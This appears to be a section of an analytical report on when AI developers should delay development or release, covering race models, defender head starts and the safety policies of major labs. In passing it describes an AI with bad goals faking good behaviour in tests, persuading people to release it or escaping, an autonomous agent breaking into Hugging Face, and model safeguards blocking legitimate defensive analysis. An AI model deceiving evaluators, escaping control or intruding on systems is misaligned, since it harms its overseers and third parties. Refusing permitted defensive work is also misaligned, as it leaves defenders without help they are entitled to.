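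A ceiling can also do harm if safety research is weak. Gan tests a simpler rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he estimates, this rule delays development by up to 52 months. The monthly hazard is lower but lasts much longer, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 per cent.

### Delaying only the public release

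All of Gan's pauses stop or slow the development of stronger models. A company that delays only the public release may keep using its new model to build the next one. In Gan's formula, the state hazard from internal use and the step hazard from further progress would both continue. The delay might speed up that progress, because chips that would have served customers become available for research. In Gan's scenario, moving all of those chips to capability research would make that research 38 per cent faster at a given level of capability.

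*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that holding back a public release can make people less safe. The essay mainly concerns an AI system that seizes power, either for its own ends or a small group's. Such a system would probably get its goals from the earlier AI that helped to build it inside the company. Once the company had handed its research to an AI with bad goals, delaying the public release of a later model would come too late. The later model might be able to fake good behaviour in tests, persuade people to release it, or escape.

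A longer gap between internal use and public release also leaves outsiders with an outdated picture of what AI can do. Independent researchers can't study the newest model, and governments may not see that they need to act. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later. The essay tentatively concludes that the company should have released it soon after training. Giving selected researchers and businesses access would provide some of the same benefits but would inform the public less.

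The argument is weaker for misuse. If the main danger is criminals using a model to attack computer networks, keeping it from the public addresses that danger directly, and giving it to defenders first lets them fix weaknesses. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but expects the benefit to fade or reverse over several years as society falls behind. It calls faster AI research perhaps the biggest drawback of public release, because competitors can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its output. It also accepts that delaying public release may be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

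There is little direct evidence for any of this. The essay illustrates its main danger with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the public sees only models that are months out of date while a company's internal AI takes over its research. Still, the basic test supports the essay's central point. If a company counts both misuse by customers and a disaster inside the company in L, but uses the fall in misuse as its estimate of p0 − p1 for both, it will overstate the benefit of delaying public release.

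Laws can encourage the same mistake. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. Liability for damage could have a similar effect, since internal use rarely harms outsiders directly. Both give a company a reason to postpone release without necessarily giving it a reason to slow internal work. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It would also have companies release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public before using them in their own research.

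## How do rivals change the cost of waiting?

Most of the calculations so far assume the developer has no rivals. A rival with a similar system affects both sides of the basic test, (p0 − p1) × L > c × t. It raises c for the developer, because customers who would have waited for the new model can buy the rival's instead. It may also reduce p0 − p1, because criminals can use the rival's model too, so holding one system back prevents less harm.

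Both effects make a company less willing to wait. But society loses almost nothing when a customer switches to an equally good model, so a close rival raises the company's cost of delay while lowering society's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This private pressure is widely recognised, and economists and philosophers have built several models of how it affects safety.

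### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

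A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

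s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams each choose complete safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2.

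| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams see when caution would lose them the race. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety further, which leaves little safety if the two are close in capability.

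Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Releasing early for fear of coming second

In the race to the precipice model, caution lowers a team's chance of winning, but teams do not choose when to act. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had modelled that kind of choice in 1985, for firms adopting a new technology. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies their approach to AI. Two firms each develop a model that improves over time, but at a slowing rate. Whichever firm releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

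In Qi's example, a model's quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and firms discount future income at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. For a firm with the whole market, a release at time t is worth:

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

The release's value peaks at 0.715 when t is the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.40. By then the model has reached 91 per cent of its maximum quality.

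Suppose there are two firms, and the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market. If both planned to release at 2.40, each would get half of 0.715, or 0.358. But either could release a moment earlier and get 60 per cent, or 0.429. The other firm would expect this and plan to release even earlier.

The undercutting stops when going first is worth no more than coming second. A firm that has already lost the first place has no reason to hurry, so it releases at 2.40 and gets 40 per cent of 0.715, which is 0.286. The first release therefore comes when:

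0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.286

The solution is a development time of about 0.72, when the model has reached only 51 per cent of its maximum quality. The risk of coming second has shortened development by 70 per cent.

| Firms | First mover's share | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.28 | 25% |

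In the last row, the two followers split the remaining 40 per cent of the market, so coming second is worth less and the first release is earlier.

In Qi's model, both firms release at time 0.72. But by his own figures, they would then split the market and get 0.238 each, less than the 0.286 that either could get by letting the other go first and waiting until 2.40 to release. One of them should therefore wait, as the second firm does in the standard version of Fudenberg and Tirole's game, so rivalry makes the first release too early but not necessarily the second.

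Qi calls the paper preliminary and incomplete, and its results depend on the assumption that more development always makes a model safer. He sets the harm from a release at (1 − quality)², which makes 2.64 the best release date for society. A lone firm that ignores the harm would release at 2.40, almost as late, so rivalry is the main reason firms release too early in this example. But further training can also make a model better at dangerous tasks, so a lone firm that took its time might release something more harmful.

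He also concludes that mandatory delays backfire. Suppose a regulator makes firms wait 0.36 units of time between announcing a finished model and releasing it, and firms cannot change the model during the wait. Qi argues that they would announce at 0.36 so they could still release at 0.72, and the model's quality would be 30 per cent instead of 51 per cent. He accepts that this result depends on freezing the model at the announcement, and that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep working during the wait.

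Even with the freeze, his algebra does not support the result. The wait reduces the values of leading and following by the same proportion, so they are still equal at 0.72. The firms would announce then, and the public would get the same model 0.36 units later.

Preemption also weakens the case for waiting to learn more. The option value of waiting depends on being able to act later on the same terms, and a firm that expects a rival to move first cannot count on that. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a preemption game to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development even though the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay.

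### When each firm would stop if the other did

The firms in Qi's model ignore harm to others. But a large enough disaster would also destroy their own profits, so even a selfish firm has a reason to hold back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

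*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, both face the hazard of a disaster that would end their profits. When the firms are level, they keep going as long as the proportional increase in a firm's profits from another step exceeds the hazard that step adds.

In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows steadily, while a better product raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3. If customers never switch between the firms, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after about 1.0 units of time. The chance of disaster by then is 22 per cent. If being ahead also wins customers from the rival, adding 0.5 to the rate, the firms may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units. The chance of disaster is then 78 per cent. All the extra risk comes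 from competing for each other's customers, even though neither firm gains any because they stay level throughout.

Beyond that point, each firm would rather stop, provided that the other does too. Both can stop if each can see immediately that the other has done so. If detection is slow, a firm that stops alone lets its rival get ahead while the danger continues. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. The same happens if each firm puts too high a probability on its rival never stopping.

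*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Two firms that start level with safety research can race ahead of it or keep pace with it. Keeping pace is more profitable for both if the hazard from racing, suitably averaged over time, is greater than the profit growth they give up. For example, if profits would grow by 40 per cent a year at full speed and 20 per cent at the safe pace, the hazard has to exceed 20 per cent a year.

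That is a high threshold, because these firms count only their own lost profits. Any concern for the rest of society would lower it. Even above the threshold, both firms may race, because a firm deciding alone also counts the customers it could take from the other. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and at high levels only pacing is.

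A slower pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built. A company that keeps a new model internal for months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Delaying public release without slowing internal work could therefore make rivals more suspicious.

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so news about a strong rival can only lead them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so each can decide whether to hold back based on whether the other does.

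The danger also depends on how many firms are competing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose on average from reaching AGI. This can happen partly because a firm that drops out still faces the danger that the others create.

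*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience for future income, disregard for the danger that a firm's progress creates for others, and the contest to come first. Impatience would still give a firm without rivals a reason to hurry, but the firm would bear the whole industry's losses and have nobody to beat.

### Whom does withholding delay?

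The race models explain why a company might refuse to wait, but not how much waiting would protect the public. That depends on who else could supply the same capability, and to whom.

Commey considers a laboratory that has finished a model useful for both attacking and defending computer systems. If the laboratory withholds it, a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal it, train a copy on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or the volunteers who maintain free software may have none of these options. Withholding the model could then delay defenders longer than attackers.

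In his main example, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders need 1.43 years. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model on the first day would give everyone access, so at the one-year mark it would have raised the attackers' chance of access by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

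Commey shows that withholding a system gives attackers a relative advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If attackers instead needed five years to find one and defenders eight months, release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

Even if withholding a model gives attackers a relative advantage, that alone does not justify release. Withholding still delays some attacks, and the model may be much more useful for attack than for defence. Casual criminals have little chance of finding a substitute, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit of the model.

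The figures of 1.05 and 1.43 years are only illustrations. Commey tested four policies on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing the model for download with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, and giving defenders early access before publishing it was best in 31 per cent. Permanent control by the laboratory was best in 18 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for permanent control moved between 8 and 32 per cent when he narrowed or widened the range of inputs.

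Restrictions on AI models can hamper defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model run on its own machines. Many victims would lack the skill and hardware to do this. The case does not show that a wider release would have prevented the attack, which came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

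### A head start for defenders

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. This helps only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's main example, defenders take about five months on average to protect their systems after getting access. A three-month head start has a 42 per cent chance of success, a six-month head start 60 per cent, and a one-year head start 70 per cent. Even an unlimited head start succeeds 72 per cent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed two years and attackers only three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11 per cent of the time.

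*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between attackers and defenders week by week. Attackers have to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it. Defenders have to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it everywhere. Better AI raises the chance that each step succeeds in a given week. The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by that chance, and the times below are the sums of these steps for a single flaw.

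| AI model used | Attackers have a working exploit | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, attackers would typically have been ready three weeks before the patch. Under an embargo, both sides would have used Opus 4.6, and attackers would have been ready one week before the patch. If only defenders had Mythos Preview, they would have shipped the patch in ten weeks, two weeks before attackers were ready. Early access helps defenders by giving them a stronger model than attackers have, while immediate release and an embargo leave both sides with the same model.

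Landolt and colleagues then let the laboratory choose the length of the window, subtracting a fixed penalty for each week of delay. The best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week window lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.27 per week, from 0.34 under immediate release. When they varied their estimates of what each model can do, for four successive pairs of models, early access was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials, depending on the pair.

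The best window shrinks as the cost of delay rises. The 24-week result assumes that the weekly cost of delay is a twentieth of the damage that one exploit does each week to unpatched systems, and there are no public data to check this. It also assumes that the laboratory counts all the damage to defenders as its own loss. A laboratory that counted only a tenth of that damage would act as if the cost of delay were ten times as high, and would choose a shorter window or none.

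GPT-5.1 played five simulated experts, who estimated the weekly chances of success from test results, so the ranking of the policies is more credible than any exact number of weeks. The simulation also leaves out rival laboratories, so attackers stay a full generation behind until the window closes. In practice, if a competitor released an equally capable system in week ten, the defenders' head start would end that week.

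### How long are the leads?

The useful length of a hold depends on the developer's lead over its nearest rival. If the rival is four months behind and does not speed up, a six-week hold delays the capability's arrival by the full six weeks. A six-month hold delays it by only four months, so the last two months of waiting achieve much less.

The best evidence on models that anyone can download comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. According to Commey, it reported in July 2026 that leading downloadable models performed as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The 24-week window is about five and a half months, so attackers might get a downloadable equivalent of the restricted model by about the time the window closed.

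Attackers may gain a capability before or after a rival releases a downloadable model that has it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its Kimi K3 model for download in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Some attackers would be unable to use it until they found that hardware. Others might steal a closed model long before a downloadable one matched it.

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The project also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are forecasters' judgements. They are compatible if the first measures how long ago the leader was where its rival is now, because a slower rival would take longer to cover the same ground. The year is the relevant figure for a decision to pause, and a six-week halt would use up about an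 eighth of it.

Leads among the top companies are probably much shorter. Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new frontier models between 12 and 24 November 2025. Similar release dates do not prove equal capability, and companies may rush or hold back a launch to match a competitor's. Still, a company whose closest rival is only weeks behind can delay a danger by only weeks unless the rival waits too.

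### "If we wait, others will not"

Developers often cite competition from rivals as a reason to go ahead. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. This argument depends on a prediction about what rivals will do, and a company can estimate the probability that the prediction is right.

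In the earlier example, four weeks' work averts $200 million of expected harm, and the company counts all of it. If rivals also wait, half the customers postpone their spending, so the delay costs about $100 million and the company's net gain is $100 million. If rivals go ahead, customers leave and the delay costs $200 million. If criminals could do just as much damage with a rival's model, the hold would also avert nothing in that case. The company should then wait only if the chance that rivals will wait is above two-thirds.

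Society needs much less confidence that rivals will copy the hold. If they go ahead instead, most of the $200 million moves to them, so the public loses little. The public gains if they do copy it, so even a modest chance of that makes the hold worthwhile. This reasoning fails if the rivals are more careless, because a hold would then move customers to more dangerous systems.

There is little direct evidence on whether companies copy restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, a leader that holds back might encourage its follower to do the same, both by setting an example and by narrowing the gap. But volunteers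 in a game have no investors or staff to answer to, and the finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis.

Companies respond to each other's speed. Qi recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources to speed up the company's response. Examples of companies copying each other's caution are easier to find in their statements and policies. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Several leading developers have also adopted similar safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence of how well these work in the long run.

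The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If every company expects the others to go ahead, each has a reason to go ahead too, and all of them turn out to be right. This can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range, where the same firms facing the same hazard could settle into either racing or pacing. A record of rivals going ahead shows what they did when they expected a race, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do after seeing a competitor stop.

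### The unilateralist's curse

The existence of several rival developers can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose five companies have each built a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 12 companies, it is 72 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act for all, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, whose estimate is often mistaken.

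A company about to release something its competitors have held back should therefore ask why they did so, since they may have seen a danger that it missed. If the five companies shared their test results and released only when at least three judged the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The curse is weaker when companies make the same mistakes, for example because they all rely on the same tests. It also does not apply if competitors have held nothing back and simply lack a comparable system. The leading company often can't tell whether they have one, because companies keep their most advanced models private.

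The argument that "others will release it anyway" and the unilateralist's curse both assume that many companies can act, but they concern different situations. The argument applies when a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model next week, since one company's restraint then achieves little. If rivals have the model and are holding it back, the curse applies instead, and the company that releases the model creates the danger by itself.

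## What do AI companies' safety policies say about delay?

Before a model is ready, a company can decide how much weight to give the cost of delay. Several frontier developers have published policies on when they will hold back a system. These policies determine whether lost benefits or a rival's progress can count as a reason to go ahead.

The strictest rule is an unconditional ban on releasing a model without adequate safeguards. In effect, it replaces the basic test with a limit on p0, the probability of harm if the company goes ahead now. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per cent and a new model carries a 2 per cent risk. The company must hold the model back whether a week's wait costs $50 million or $5 billion, so nobody has to estimate the cost. A conditional rule allows exceptions, for example when a rival has already released something just as dangerous. Someone then has to judge whether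 the exception applies, and the cost of delay can influence that judgement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A revision in October 2024 relaxed some rules for testing models but kept the commitment to pause.

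The promise was less absolute than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of its staff, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic also decided which safeguards were adequate. In May 2025, it first applied its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. That same month, it amended the level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said insider theft contributed little to the dangers in question. That may well be right, but an outsider could not tell whether a launch date had also influenced the change.

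### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

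In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems with the old policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not finish until more powerful models were already available.

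Anthropic had met the third level's requirements at what it called reasonable cost, but one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. A RAND report it cited described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have solved this problem by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it believed this would defeat the policy's purpose.

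The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that users, employees and the AI itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include security research, better records of its development work and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe. If its safeguards fall short of the required standard, it now has to describe the gap in public, whereas under the old policy the gap was a reason to stop.

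### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic describes such gaps in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must include a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks and, if so, why. The policy refers to benefits to the world, so Anthropic's revenue should not count as a benefit in itself.

A company can make this determination and still miss a worthwhile delay. Suppose a model brings the world benefits of $50 million a week, or $2.6 billion over a year, and carries a 2 per cent chance of a $20 billion harm. The expected harm is $400 million, less than a sixth of the benefits, so the benefits seem to justify the risk. But if four weeks' work would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, the delay would avert $300 million of expected harm and forgo $200 million of benefits, so the company should wait. To discover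 this, it would have to compare releasing the model now with releasing it four weeks later, which the policy does not require.

The timing of the reports also limits their influence on a particular decision, because Anthropic doesn't publish one with every model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the analysis doesn't have to weigh them against the benefits.

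Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) express the main claims in words, such as "low" for the expected harm from known misalignment and "very unlikely" for severe hidden misalignment. A reader can't compare "low" with an estimate of the dollars or lives lost per week of delay.

### When marginal risk carries the case

Anthropic may also justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. If it relies partly on this marginal risk argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

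The extra analysis also covers the benefits of advancing the frontier, including Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The company believes this ability depends on keeping up with its rivals. Falling behind can therefore count as a loss to the public, even though the policy gives no weight to lost sales as such.

Each company's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is large. Suppose ten companies each create an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent, and it falls only to 8.6 per cent if one company stops. Each company can truthfully report that stopping alone would leave nine-tenths of the risk. If all ten go ahead for this reason, the risk remains 9.6 per cent. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this mistake because it requires the company to acknowledge when its models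 pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however little they add to the total.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The policy does not define "a major role", and the approval applies to the whole report, which may cover several models.

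### When Anthropic promises to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy lists the situations in which the company commits to delay. Both firm commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
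| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

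These commitments apply where waiting would set Anthropic back relatively little. A company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind. If every competitor has strong safeguards, Anthropic would mainly be catching up with precautions they have already taken. The last row of the table describes a close race with a careless rival. A delay would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, and Anthropic is free to go ahead.

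Anthropic can also go ahead when it is unsure about its competitors, because each commitment requires clear or strong evidence. If four competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

In April 2026, Anthropic added to its policy that it could still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. Later that month, the company authorised the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

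The definition of a highly capable model, which determines when the promises apply, has also changed. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also covers models if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Overall progress is unchanged, so the promises to delay would not apply unless the models could also replace the researchers. Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, when progress feeds on itself. Anthropic's policy page (2026)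 still listed version 3.4 as current in early December.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's policy is closer to an unconditional rule. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a model at the High level, one step below Critical, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group does not consider the benefits of a release when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

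The group considers what rivals' models already make possible. It also tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is the closest the framework comes to mentioning the cost of delay.

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

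These conditions rule out some common arguments for haste. OpenAI cannot justify using the clause by saying that it expects a rival to release a dangerous model next month, or that it is losing customers. But the clause could still permit a large reduction in safety. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50 per cent of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 90 per cent to stopping 55 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It would then have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

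Under the strictest rule, which applies to Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule does not mention benefits or revenue. But OpenAI writes the standard, so how long the halt lasts depends partly on how quickly it does so and how demanding the standard is.

When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching that level. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level two weeks later, so it was revising its strictest rule at about the time the rule first applied. In late September, OpenAI was still working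 on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks training should require.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

When Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it acknowledged that stronger security could slow innovation and make AI less widely available. It aimed to balance these drawbacks against the risks but gave no method for doing so.

Under the February 2025 version of its framework, when a model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability, Google DeepMind makes it generally available only after a corporate governance body has accepted the argument for its safety. But the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones, because some measures do little for society unless everyone takes them.

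| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can benefits count? | Yes, the company must weigh them against the risks | Not when judging whether safeguards are sufficient | Yes, as part of a general aim to balance risk and innovation |
| Can rivals count? | Yes, through marginal risk and the promises to delay | Yes, as part of the existing risk and through the clause on rivals | Yes, its measures may depend on what others adopt |
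| Can the cost of waiting count? | Indirectly, as lost benefits or lost influence | Barely, through the preference for less disruptive measures | Indirectly, as slower innovation |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Corporate governance bodies |
| What must the company publish? | Risk Reports, with some redactions | Test results and reasons for major releases, and any lowering of safeguards because of a rival | No full safety case for each model, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

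### Realism, or the loss of a safeguard?

Supporters of Anthropic's change see it as realistic. A company that pauses alone may bear the whole private cost of delay while the danger continues elsewhere. If it has promised to pause regardless of what others do, it must either accept that outcome or find a way round its own rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argues that the old policy never bound the company as tightly as those readers thought.

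The opposing view is that the promise was valuable because it kept commercial considerations out of the decision. Staff who wanted more time only had to show that the safeguards were not ready, not that the delay was worth the lost sales. Under the new policy, someone can reply that the benefits justify the risk or that a rival will release a similar model anyway, and the people who assess these arguments work for a company that gains from going ahead.

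Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's review of its old policy. The company concluded that making safeguards a condition of launch had pushed it to develop stronger ones, including better filters for dangerous requests. Under the new policy, Anthropic tries to maintain that pressure by setting public safety goals and grading its own progress. It does not treat these goals as hard commitments, so missing one would embarrass the company but would not stop a launch.

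Both sides have a point, because Anthropic's old promise to pause was easier to escape than it appeared but still affected how the company worked. The critics have a stronger case about the timing, because Anthropic gave up the promise before the situation meant to justify doing so had arisen. It could have kept the pause as the default and allowed an exception once it had confirmed that a rival was going ahead without strong safeguards, much as OpenAI's clause does. Its policy instead treats delay as the exception and requires strong evidence before the promise to delay applies. Models of competitive races support making restraint depend on rivals, but that reasoning would fit either arrangement.

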